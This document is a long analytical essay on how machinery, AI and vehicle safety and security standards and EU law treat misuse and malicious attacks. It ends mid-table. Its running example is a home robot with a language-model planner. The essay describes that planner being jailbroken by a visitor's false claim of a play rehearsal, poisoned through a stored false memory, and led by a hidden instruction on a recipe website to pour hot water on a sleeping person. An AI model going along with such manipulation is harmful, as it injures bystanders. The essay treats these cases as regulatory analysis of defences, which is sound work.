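Checking the action and leaving the wording to the planner may work better. MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on control systems and defences against them. Its entry *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) recommends validating both user inputs and actions against operational ranges. The field controller, the computer that directly operates the equipment, should also enforce those ranges. If it finds a problem, it should substitute a safe value or enter a safe state, and record the event. MITRE links this advice to the input-validation requirements of IEC 62443.

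A separate controller could stop the home robot from tilting a hot container unless there was a cup underneath. Nobody could jailbreak this controller with words, because it would not process language. However, it would need to detect heat and recognise what was below the spout, which the existing safety controller cannot do. Reliably detecting a person under a kettle is also much harder than measuring pressure or temperature.

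### From safety analysis to security analysis

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, has mentioned deliberate attack since 2010. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the relevant clauses. Designers must determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that malevolent or unauthorised action is a reasonably foreseeable security threat, they should carry out a security threat analysis. If this identifies threats, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. Notes refer them to IEC 62443 for guidance.

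This clause avoids much of the dispute over whether a malicious order counts as misuse, because it lists both misuse and malevolent action, so the designer has to identify the hazard either way. The phrase "malevolent or unauthorised" covers both an authorised owner who gives a malicious order and an unauthorised stranger who gives a harmless one.

IEC 61508 requires the hazards to be identified ("shall") but only recommends the threat analysis and the vulnerability analysis ("should"). It also excludes requirements for security policies and services from its scope. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that IEC 61508's clauses are inadequate because they require no specific protective action. The chapter compares them with weaknesses that researchers from Chatham House, a British policy institute, recorded at nuclear power plants, such as operators charging their phones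 from USB ports in the control room. It concludes that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, would eliminate any of these weaknesses, even though IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment.

The criticism is fair, although IEC 61508 leaves the methods to another series by design. The larger weakness is that a designer can identify a malicious order as a hazard and then choose not to follow the reference to that series. Three later documents are meant to make the reference easier to follow.

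IEC TR 63069 explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It divides the work between a safety domain and a security domain, each with its own people and activities, and treats both assessments as parts of a higher-level risk assessment. It also defines a "security environment" as an area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. Safety engineers can then assume that security specialists will provide such an environment. For instance, a safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, covers only functional safety and relies on a threat and risk analysis of the finished application under IEC 62443.

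This assumption saves safety engineers from considering every possible attacker, but it is hard to satisfy for a robot that takes spoken orders. Someone would have to show that the countermeasures against jailbreaks were effective, and a planner's refusals alone would probably not be enough evidence.

ISO/TR 22100-4, a 2018 technical report, is for machine makers who use ISO 12100. According to its catalogue summary, it helps them identify IT security threats that could affect safety, but gives no detailed specifications and does not cover the physical defeat of protective measures.

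The third document, IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023), is a technical specification on the security of safety-related control systems in machinery. Its annexes include examples of threats and a list of events that should trigger a new security risk assessment. The specification focuses on intentional malicious actions but excludes rewiring, exchanged components and physical bypasses. It therefore covers an intruder who reprograms the controller behind a door switch, but leaves a worker who holds a spare magnet against the switch to ISO 14119.

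IEC TS 63074 considers only the safety-related part of the control system. For the rest, a note refers to IEC 62443 and gives "productivity, performance or quality" as examples of what an attack might affect. These examples suit a conventional machine, because its guards and safety functions should protect people whatever the ordinary controls do. They fit the home robot badly, because its planner is an ordinary control that can injure somebody. If the maker added a check on pouring and classed it as a safety function, the specification would cover that check but not the planner itself.

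### What ISO 10218 now requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 did not mention cybersecurity. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared it with the 2025 edition clause by clause and found two new sections on the subject. Clause 5.1.16 requires the manufacturer to carry out a cyber threat assessment. If the assessment shows that a threat may lead to a security risk, the measures include secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encrypted protocols. Clause 7.5.11 requires the instruction handbook to describe the robot's functions for preventing unauthorised access and to tell users that they need their own organisational measures.

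The clauses on functional safety now also require manufacturers to protect the settings of safety functions, for example with checksums that reveal a change, and to have countermeasures against safety messages that arrive late or corrupted. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), confirms that the new requirements apply only where safety is at stake, so they would not cover the theft of a customer's production data unless it also endangered somebody.

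ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, which defers to IEC 62443, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443 but considers the result good. The committee was also working on ISO 20218-3, which would give fuller guidance on cybersecurity.

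A careful manufacturer of a warehouse robot with a language-model planner could include jailbreaks in the threat assessment, since Hartmann and colleagues' account does not limit the assessment to network intrusions. But the measures they list mainly control access or protect communication, and the specification that ISO 10218 refers to covers only safety-related controls. A less careful manufacturer could encrypt every connection and authenticate every worker without considering whether those workers might jailbreak the robot.

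The general risk assessment would still apply. The 2025 edition replaces its detailed instructions for risk assessment with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100:2010, so whether the assessment must cover a malicious order from an authorised worker depends on how the dispute over foreseeable misuse is resolved. Because the requirement names the 2010 edition, the exclusion of illegal misuse in the draft revision of ISO 12100 would not automatically apply.

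### Why the fields separated

Safety and security became separate fields partly because older industrial robots had no outside connections. Zhu and colleagues point out that the main concern was making robots safe and reliable, and that cybersecurity mattered little until robots were connected to networks.

Attackers, unlike components, also adapt, so security evidence becomes outdated while safety evidence tends to become stronger with time. A million hours without a dangerous failure in a relay are good evidence that the next thousand will be safe too, but a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough.

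Safety assessors and security specialists treat software changes differently. An assessor approves a particular version of a system, and changing its software may mean repeating some of the tests. Security specialists want to patch a weakness as soon as they find it. Zhu and colleagues note that industrial robots seldom receive regular updates because their operators want them to run without interruption. A language-model planner would make this conflict worse. Its maker may want to change the model every few weeks to block new jailbreaks, and each change could alter how the robot handles ordinary requests.

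Security measures can also create hazards. BIS's *Industrial Communication Networks*, a synopsis from India's standards body, warns that the way organisations often deploy IT security measures can cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. The CENELEC draft states that authentication must not prevent local emergency actions. The home robot should therefore stop when anyone tells it to, even if it does not recognise the voice, but should be much more selective about whose instructions to pour it follows.

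### Whether they should stay apart

According to ELE Times, it is "always controversial" whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity at all. There are good practical reasons to keep the subjects separate, since each needs its own expertise and a combined standard would have to change as quickly as the attacks did. A single team that tried to combine failure rates with guesses about attackers might also produce a figure that neither field could defend. Separation is useful in the robot too, because if the force limit runs on its own controller, the maker can update the planner frequently without changing the part that an assessor has approved.

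Zhu and colleagues argue against treating safety in isolation, because weak IT security is itself a potential hazard. The MiR-100 attack supports them, since the reliability of the robot's safety controller was no use once an attacker had changed the program. But this is mainly an argument for protecting safety functions, and IEC TS 63074 and the new edition of ISO 10218 already address much of that problem.

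Jailbreaks provide a stronger argument, because both teams can do their jobs and still miss them. A safety engineer who notices that someone might order the robot to scald a person could class this as malicious and pass it to the security team. The security engineer would find an authorised speaker, intact software and an unaltered message, and might reasonably report no breach, leaving neither team responsible for the hazard.

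The two teams could close this gap without full integration. They could keep separate methods and update schedules but share one list of hazards, with a named person responsible for each entry, including those that involve no break-in. Methods for combined safety and security analysis already exist, and standards writers are connecting the fields through EN 50742 on protecting machinery against corruption and ISO/SAE 21434 on the cybersecurity of road vehicles. IEC 61508 already requires designers to list malevolent action as a hazard, so the main thing missing is a firm duty to address it.

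## How EU law joins misuse and malicious attempts

Anyone who sells a machine in the European Union has to meet legal safety requirements, whichever standards they follow. From 20 January 2027, these requirements will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Directive dealt with misuse but did not mention malicious attack. Under the Regulation, a maker will have to consider both before putting the CE marking on a robot.

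The requirements, set out in Annex III, are mandatory but broadly worded. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet one in full, the maker must come as close as possible. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, fill in the detail. A maker may meet the requirements another way, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers.

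### Whether a home robot is machinery

The Regulation clearly applies to a warehouse robot. It may not apply to a home robot, because the European Union's consolidated *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. The preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example, and the maker of a robot that carries cups around a kitchen might claim the same exclusion. However, the Commission cited the European version of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, under the Machinery Directive, which suggests that such robots count as machinery.

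If the home robot does count, its maker has to expect untrained users. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose machine may reach consumers should take into account that they have less knowledge and experience than professionals.

### The duty to consider misuse

The European Union defines reasonably foreseeable misuse almost as Guide 51 does, except that it judges the use against the instructions. The definition does not mention motive or lawfulness.

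Section 1.1.2(c) requires the maker to envisage foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, both when designing the machine and when writing the instructions. As under the Directive, the design must prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Where appropriate, the instructions must also warn of wrong uses that experience has shown might occur. If owners of similar robots have already published ways to jailbreak them, the maker of a new one can hardly claim that jailbreaking was unforeseeable.

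Section 1.1.2 of Annex III applies in all cases, whereas most of the Annex's requirements apply only if the hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the duty to consider misuse by describing the robot's conditions of use narrowly.

### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9, which has no counterpart in the Directive, concerns interference with a machine's hardware, software and data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". Hardware that carries signals or data relevant to such software needs the same protection. The machine must be able to show which software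 it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its software or configuration.

These duties fit the attack on the MiR-100 transport robot well, since the attacker replaced its safety program with an altered one. But they fit a jailbreak badly, because no file changes and the log of interventions stays empty when the visitor tells the home robot that everyone is rehearsing a play.

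The visitor's words reach the robot unaltered, through the channel meant for them, which weakens the argument that they are data and that a lie corrupts them. The argument is stronger for a robot that stores information between conversations. The visitor might persuade it to store the false claim that the man on the sofa likes to be woken with hot water, and that entry could affect what the robot does a week after the visitor has gone home. If the robot relies on its memory to act safely, an authority could reasonably treat the entry as corrupted data.

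The rule on connected devices can apply even when nothing has been altered. If the robot fetches a recipe from a website and follows a hidden instruction to tip the pan, communication with a remote device has led to a hazardous situation, even though the robot's software is intact. The rule may cover some prompt injections that the rest of section 1.1.9 does not. It would not cover a visitor who reads the same instruction aloud, because no device has connected to the robot. Taken literally, it would also cover a harmful order that the owner types into a phone app, but the section's heading, "Protection against corruption", makes it doubtful that the legislators meant to go that far.

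### Malicious attempts from third parties

Point (a) of section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This clause comes closest in EU machinery law to covering a jailbreak, because it does not require the attacker to alter any software. A planner turns people's commands into movement, so a maker would struggle to argue that it is outside the control system. A stranger who shouts through an open window to talk the robot into scalding somebody is making a malicious attempt, and few people would call it unforeseeable.

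Recital 25 of the preamble limits the duty to "proportionate measures" for protecting the product's safety. The maker must ensure the robot is reasonably hard to turn against people, but does not have to defeat every attacker.

It is harder to say who counts as a third party, because neither the 38 definitions in Article 3 nor the separate list in Annex III includes the term. In everyday legal language, a third party is someone outside a relationship between two others. If those two are the maker and the buyer, the visitor is a third party but the owner is not. The owner could then order the robot to hurt somebody without making the kind of attempt that point (a) describes.

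If the relationship is instead between the machine and its operator, the clause may exclude the visitor too. The European Union defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and a visitor who gives the robot an order is arguably operating it. This reading is implausible, because the clause would stop protecting against hackers and shouting strangers once the robot obeyed them.

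"Third party" could also be read more widely, to mean anyone other than the manufacturer. Recital 57 gives this reading some support, because it tells member states to act against markings that might mislead "third parties" about the meaning of the CE marking, and buyers most need that protection. A recital about markings is weak evidence for the meaning of a safety requirement, but it shows that the legislators did not always use "third parties" to exclude customers.

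Some practitioners also apply the clause to insiders. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards* cites point (a) among the legal requirements that bear on workers who disable guards. It reports German accident-insurance surveys which found that people, presumably mostly workers at the companies, had manipulated about 27% of machines, permanently or temporarily. But IBF does not explain why these workers would be third parties, and "malicious" does not describe them well either, because most of them want to get on with their work.

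The full clause may cover the owner without settling the question. It requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences", and malicious attempts from third parties are only one example of these. An owner's order to scald somebody is intended and comes from outside the control system. But an order to make tea is also an intended external influence, and the robot is supposed to follow it. A court would have to read the clause as requiring the robot to withstand only influences that lead to danger. That would be sensible, but it stretches a phrase that engineers associate with vibration, moisture and radio interference.

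### The recital on lawful behaviour

Recital 69, however, states that machinery should count as non-compliant only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That seems to exclude crimes such as deliberately scalding a sleeping man. But if the recital limited every requirement in Annex III, the rule on malicious attempts would have almost no effect, because nearly all such attempts are unlawful.

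Recital 51 confirms that the legislators wanted that rule to have an effect, stating that the Regulation should include requirements to address malicious third-party actions that affect safety. It also allows a maker to rely, to the appropriate extent, on a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme to show that a product meets those requirements. A certificate based on encryption and access control would be weak evidence that nobody could get the robot to pour by talking to it.

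Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its binding provisions, so recital 69 cannot cancel section 1.2.1(a). One way to reconcile them is to apply recital 69 to how people use a machine and section 1.2.1(a) to what outsiders do to it. On this reading, the recital does not cover a hacker who breaks in over Wi-Fi, because the hacker is attacking the robot rather than using it. The owner's malicious order is harder to classify, because it is an unlawful use of the robot and the owner may not be a third party.

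The wording of recital 69 allows a reading that would exclude much less. It refers to conditions of use that *could* result from lawful behaviour, without requiring that the behaviour be lawful on a particular occasion. A robot might tilt a full kettle over an occupied sofa because a six-year-old invented a game, because the owner said "pour it there" and pointed vaguely, or because somebody wanted to hurt the man lying on it. The first two causes are lawful and predictable. On this reading, a robot that is unsafe in those conditions fails to comply, even though a criminal could bring about the same conditions. This reading fits the text and purpose of the law better than a test of each speaker's intentions, which a manufacturer could not apply at the design stage.

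It would still leave out acts that nobody could lawfully bring about, such as an elaborate order to lock a person in a room and start a fire. The legislators probably did not work through such cases. The Low Voltage Directive of 2014 has a recital with nearly the same words, so the phrase is probably standard text for product law.

### Requirements that apply whoever gives the order

Several clauses in Annex III apply regardless of the speaker's identity or motive. One, in section 1.2.1, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space".

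The home robot's maker could define pouring as filling a cup that stands on a table, and exclude the area around the sofa from the space where the robot may carry hot liquids. The visitor's order would then take the robot outside both its task and its space, and the maker would have to prevent this however the visitor phrased the order. But the maker writes the definitions, and if it defines the task as "household assistance" and the space as the whole home, the robot could scald the man without leaving either. The general duty to reduce risk should discourage such a loose definition, but the clause does not prohibit it.

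It is also uncertain whether a language-model planner is self-evolving. Its developers trained it by machine learning, but a robot may run a fixed copy that changes only when the maker sends an update. Recital 55 contrasts self-evolving systems with software that cannot learn and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A fixed planner fits neither description, because it has stopped learning but can still compose sequences of actions that nobody programmed. A planner that stores what it learns about a household is more plausibly partially self-evolving. The distinction makes little sense for jailbreaks, which work on both fixed models and those that keep learning.

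A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A maker would therefore need outside assessment if it treated a learning planner's refusals as a safety function, but might not if it treated them as an ordinary feature. This gives makers a reason to leave refusals out of the safety case, even if they rely on them in practice.

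Other clauses may cover the owner more directly. Section 1.2.1 requires the maker to prevent changes to settings or rules, "generated by the machinery or related product or by operators", where those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose the owner tells the robot that from now on it should pour whenever it hears the word "action". This looks like a new rule from an operator, and the clause does not require the operator to be a third party. A single jailbreak is different because it leaves the robot's rules in place but causes the planner to treat them as inapplicable this time.

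The requirements for control devices in section 1.2.2 were written when machines had levers and push buttons, but they also suit a microphone well. If one device can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent it from starting while somebody is. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. A home robot that announced "I am going to pour hot water over the sofa" and waited would give the man a chance to wake up. Asking the visitor for confirmation would not help, so the check for people in the danger zone is more useful.

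Under section 1.1.6, a self-evolving machine should also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Section 1.5.5 requires steps to protect people from contact with very hot material or its ejection. It does not distinguish between a kettle that slips and one that the robot tips on request.

### How EN 50742 would work

CENELEC is writing a harmonised standard, EN 50742, to help makers meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. Its technical committee began work in summer 2024, and CENELEC sent out a draft in December 2025 for comment by 27 February 2026.

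IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes the method in three steps. In the first, the maker identifies critical assets, the parts of the control system whose manipulation would directly affect safety. They include safety-related software, communication between sensors and actuators, and all physical and digital interfaces. For the home robot, the force and speed limits would be at the top of the list.

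The maker then analyses the threats to each asset by weighing potential attackers' capabilities against the effort an attack would take. An annex gives example tables that take account of the machine's exposure, the attacker's capability and the time available. The results would be quite different for a packaging machine in a locked factory and a radio-controlled loading crane on a public street. The worked examples include both kinds of machine.

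Finally, the maker assigns each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3, based on the likelihood of a successful attack and the severity of the possible injury. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for cases where an attack is highly probable or almost certain. The scale is therefore based on the machine's exposure and the possible harm, whereas the levels in IEC 62443 describe the strength of the attacker.

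A maker can choose between two routes to adequate protection. The standard's own route, meant for makers who do not apply IEC 62443 in full, starts from a threat analysis in line with ISO 12100 and leads to measures suited to machinery. The other route is to apply the parts of IEC 62443 on development processes, whole systems and components, which would suit a large manufacturer that already has a security team.

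On either route, the measures include closing unused ports, authenticating people who want to change safety settings, detecting altered messages and starting only software the manufacturer has signed. The standard also covers secure updates and evidence of interference. Logs must be readable, and physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace digital records where these are impractical.

The standard seems to cover owners who interfere with their own robots, for example by reprogramming the force limit. One catalogue entry for the draft gives its purpose as preventing accidental and intentional corruption, "including malicious third-party actions". In the German edition, CENELEC refers to intentional corruption "(including malicious)" and does not mention third parties in that sentence. Neither wording limits intentional corruption to acts by third parties.

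CENELEC's draft would probably not cover an owner who merely talked to the robot. Its scope is hardware, software and data that could influence safety, and IBF explains that the aim is to keep existing safety functions effective, without adding new hazards to the assessment. The force and speed limits still work during the visitor's attack. If the maker had declared the planner's refusals a safety function, they would become a critical asset, and the analysis would show high exposure, an attacker who needs no special skill, and plenty of time to try. The maker might well arrive at level 3, which would give it a strong reason to protect the planner. But the measures IBF lists would protect the planner's files and connections, and a visitor can talk the planner out of a refusal without altering either.

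### Guidance and the timetable

The standard was in its final vote when IBF updated its article on 5 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had set that month as the target for publication and reported efforts to have the Official Journal cite the standard before January 2027, according to the draft minutes of a 27 April meeting, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Makers who want legal certainty need that citation because the CENELEC standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited.

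The gap matters most for machines in the Regulation's higher-risk categories. For some of these, the maker can declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard for cyber-safety, the maker may have to involve a notified body. The Commission told the April meeting that existing certificates under the Directive remain valid until they expire, but that makers still have to meet the new requirements. They can get a supplementary certificate that covers only cyber-safety, AI safety or both.

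At the same meeting, the Commission reported that stakeholders had asked it in many of their position papers to delay the cyber-safety provisions in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, so that these would start at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Commission answered that it did not foresee a delay at that point, was following negotiations on two wider packages of amendments, and was prioritising the harmonised standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested that a "Plan B" might be prudent.

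The request for a delay is understandable, because between January and December 2027 a maker may have to design security measures for the Machinery Regulation and then revise them for another law. But a delay would have postponed the only clause in EU machinery law that expressly covers malicious attempts, in a year when more robots with language-model planners will probably reach the market.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's future guide, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four of the future guide's chapters on 5 November 2026. One covers section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, so manufacturers would naturally look there for the Commission's understanding of "third parties". The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, and the Commission may still make minor adjustments to the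 chapter.

That chapter does not cover the rule on the "defined task and movement space". By October, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions, and the draft on autonomous mobile machines was still unfinished. When the Regulation starts to apply, makers may therefore have to decide for themselves whether a planner is self-evolving.

### Other EU laws on misuse and attack

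The AI Act of 2024 covers misuse and malicious attempts in separate articles. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other systems. They must also make these systems resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "outputs" matters because a jailbreak changes a planner's output without changing its software. But the word "unauthorised" excludes an owner more clearly than anything in the Machinery Regulation does.

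As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI in a machine as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment, so the duties for high-risk systems might not apply to the planner of an ordinary home robot. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A robot maker's duties under the Act, and their start dates, therefore depend on the amended text.

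The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must base their cybersecurity risk assessment on reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose, and must tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant cybersecurity risks. They must also protect data, commands, programs and configuration against manipulation "not authorised by the user". This wording fits a hacker who changes a command on its way to the robot, but not an owner who manipulates their own robot, because the owner is the user and so authorises the change.

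The Act may be more useful after the sale. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. If somebody published a sentence that reliably made a robot pour hot water on people, its maker would find it hard to argue that this was not a weakness it had to fix. According to its preamble, work done to comply with the Act could also help a manufacturer meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, though the manufacturer has to demonstrate the connection. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026 after receiving more than 250 responses to a draft, as reported in EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

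The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it considers reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. The court also considers product safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, so failure to meet section 1.2.1(a) could count against the maker.

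The Directive does not reduce the maker's liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The man on the sofa could therefore claim against the maker even though the visitor meant to hurt him, provided he could show that the robot was defective because it was so easy to get it to pour. An owner who jailbroke the robot and scalded themselves would have a weaker claim, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

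## How road-vehicle standards divide the same ground

Most road vehicles fall outside the Machinery Regulation and have their own standards and approval rules. These standards separate the causes of harm more strictly than machinery standards do. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, including those from many kinds of misuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. None of them clearly covers a driver who deliberately tricks a car's safety monitor.

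### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Many new cars have an assistance system that steers within the lane and keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead while the driver supervises. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). ISO 26262 applies if a chip in the system fails and the car swerves. Its hazard analysis produces safety goals for the whole vehicle, such as that the system must not steer the car out of the lane by itself. Each safety goal gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

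ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe if it works as its designers intended, which is often untrue of systems that rely on cameras and machine learning. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) therefore covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway, although no part has broken. The system was always poor at telling signs from cars, and the particular circumstances on that stretch of road, called a triggering condition, exposed the weakness.

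ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO published with the engineering association SAE International in 2021, deals with cybersecurity. ISO 21448 includes a table that assigns causes of harm to standards. Its main entries, with examples added, are:

| Cause of harm | Possible case | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in electronics or software | A chip fails and the car swerves | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including in AI | The car brakes for a road sign | ISO 21448 |
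| Confusing controls or displays | The driver thinks the system is on when it is off | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse, by the user or others on the road | The driver falls asleep | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack on a security vulnerability | A hacker switches off the headlamps | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Protection against faults does not automatically protect against attackers. Some safety-critical chips run the same program on two processors and compare the results to detect errors in either one. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that researchers have defeated such chips by deliberately disturbing them, such as with a brief voltage drop, even though the chips were certified for level D.

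### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO 21448 uses much the same idea of misuse as the machinery standards, but classifies it by how it contributes to an accident. Direct misuse can cause the system itself to behave dangerously. For example, if a driver switches on a motorway assistant in a town, the car may drive past a stop sign because its designers did not design it to detect one.

Indirect misuse leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but makes an accident harder to avoid or its consequences worse. If a driver falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system, the system steers no worse than before, but nobody is ready to correct its mistakes. It is also indirect misuse for a passenger to take off a seat belt in a self-driving car, because a crash could injure them more severely. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025)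 adds distraction by phones or other passengers, and loss of attention on monotonous roads.

ISO describes how several weaknesses can combine in one accident. A driver stops paying attention, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect it, perhaps because of the light. The road sensors then misread the scene, and the car follows the wrong path. The maker has to analyse the weaknesses in both the road sensors and the driver camera. It cannot attribute the accident to the driver alone, because ISO treats a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse as a functional insufficiency in its own right.

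This account of misuse is more precise than the one in machinery standards. Under it, the maker can make the system less dangerous when people misuse it and can also make the misuse itself harder or shorter.

### The exclusion of feature abuse

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still excludes feature abuse, which its scope describes as "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The scope also excludes cybersecurity threats, and a note to the definition of misuse rules out deliberate changes to the system and any use meant to hurt somebody.

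The first version of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used "feature abuse" for an intentional alteration to the system's operation. The final draft of the present edition, ISO's *Road vehicles*, replaced this with an intentional action that clearly violates the intended use, such as using a substitute hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. ISO left the example out of the published scope but kept the broader description. The change matters for systems that take instructions in words, because an instruction can violate the intended use without altering the system.

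The boundary is still unclear. ISO lists switching on a motorway assistant in town as direct misuse, within the standard's scope, even though many drivers who do this know that the manual forbids it. The word "clearly" presumably separates these drivers from one who straps a dummy hand to the wheel, but ISO does not explain how clear a violation has to be.

The next edition will probably keep the exclusion. ISO's catalogue entry for the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as due for revision, and the scope ISO has published for what appears to be the next edition again excludes deliberate violations of intended use.

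### Defeating a driver monitor

A Level 2 system has to check that the driver is still supervising. Some cars measure small forces on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. Drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a resting hand so that they can look at a phone without interruption. These drivers act deliberately, but few want to hurt anyone.

The closest factory equivalent to hanging a weight on a steering wheel is taping a magnet to a door switch. Machinery standards require the designer to consider why a worker would do this and how to prevent it, whereas ISO 21448 excludes deliberate tricks from its analysis. There is a case for the exclusion, because a carmaker cannot test every object that somebody might attach to a steering wheel, and a standard about the limits of sensors and algorithms needs a limit to its scope. But steering-wheel weights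 are among the most predictable tricks, and a carmaker could respond by supplementing the wheel sensor with an eye-tracking camera, which would also help with tired drivers.

Regulators have been less willing to leave the problem to drivers. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets approval rules for driver assistance systems and requires manufacturers to take "effective measures" against both reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver and unauthorised modification of the system's software or hardware. According to its introduction, the systems should aim to prevent foreseeable risks of "misuse or abuse". The system must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, give increasingly urgent warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond.

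Putting a weight on the steering wheel does not modify software or hardware in any ordinary sense, so it would have to count as misuse. The UNECE regulation does not define "misuse" or repeat ISO's exclusion of deliberate acts. A manufacturer that relied on ISO 21448 alone could therefore overlook a trick that an approval authority expects it to address. UNECE also acknowledges that monitoring can detect physical signs of a driver's disengagement but cannot directly measure mental attention.

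American authorities have acted against carmakers as well as sellers of such tricks. In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a device that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and silenced the warnings, to stop selling it. In 2020 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that ineffective driver monitoring had contributed to a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California. The driver had probably been playing a game on a phone, which ISO would call indirect misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

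### How carmakers rate an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 may still cover a trick that ISO 21448 excludes. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the maker carries out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example about a car's headlamps from one of the standard's annexes.

The maker first identifies an asset, meaning something of value that needs protection. Here the asset is the message that switches the headlamps on or off, and the property to protect is its integrity. The maker then describes a damage scenario, in which the headlamps go out unexpectedly while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and it hits a tree. The maker rates the impact on road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each on a four-level scale from negligible to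 severe. This crash rates as severe for safety.

The maker then works out how somebody could cause the damage. In the threat scenario, an attacker forges the message to switch off the lamps. The attack path breaks this down into steps:

1. The attacker takes over the navigation computer through its Bluetooth connection.
2. The navigation computer sends false control signals.
3. The gateway, which separates the car's internal networks, passes them on.
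4. The false signals reach the switch as a request to turn the lamps off.

The example rates the feasibility of this path as medium, on a scale from very low to high. A matrix then combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
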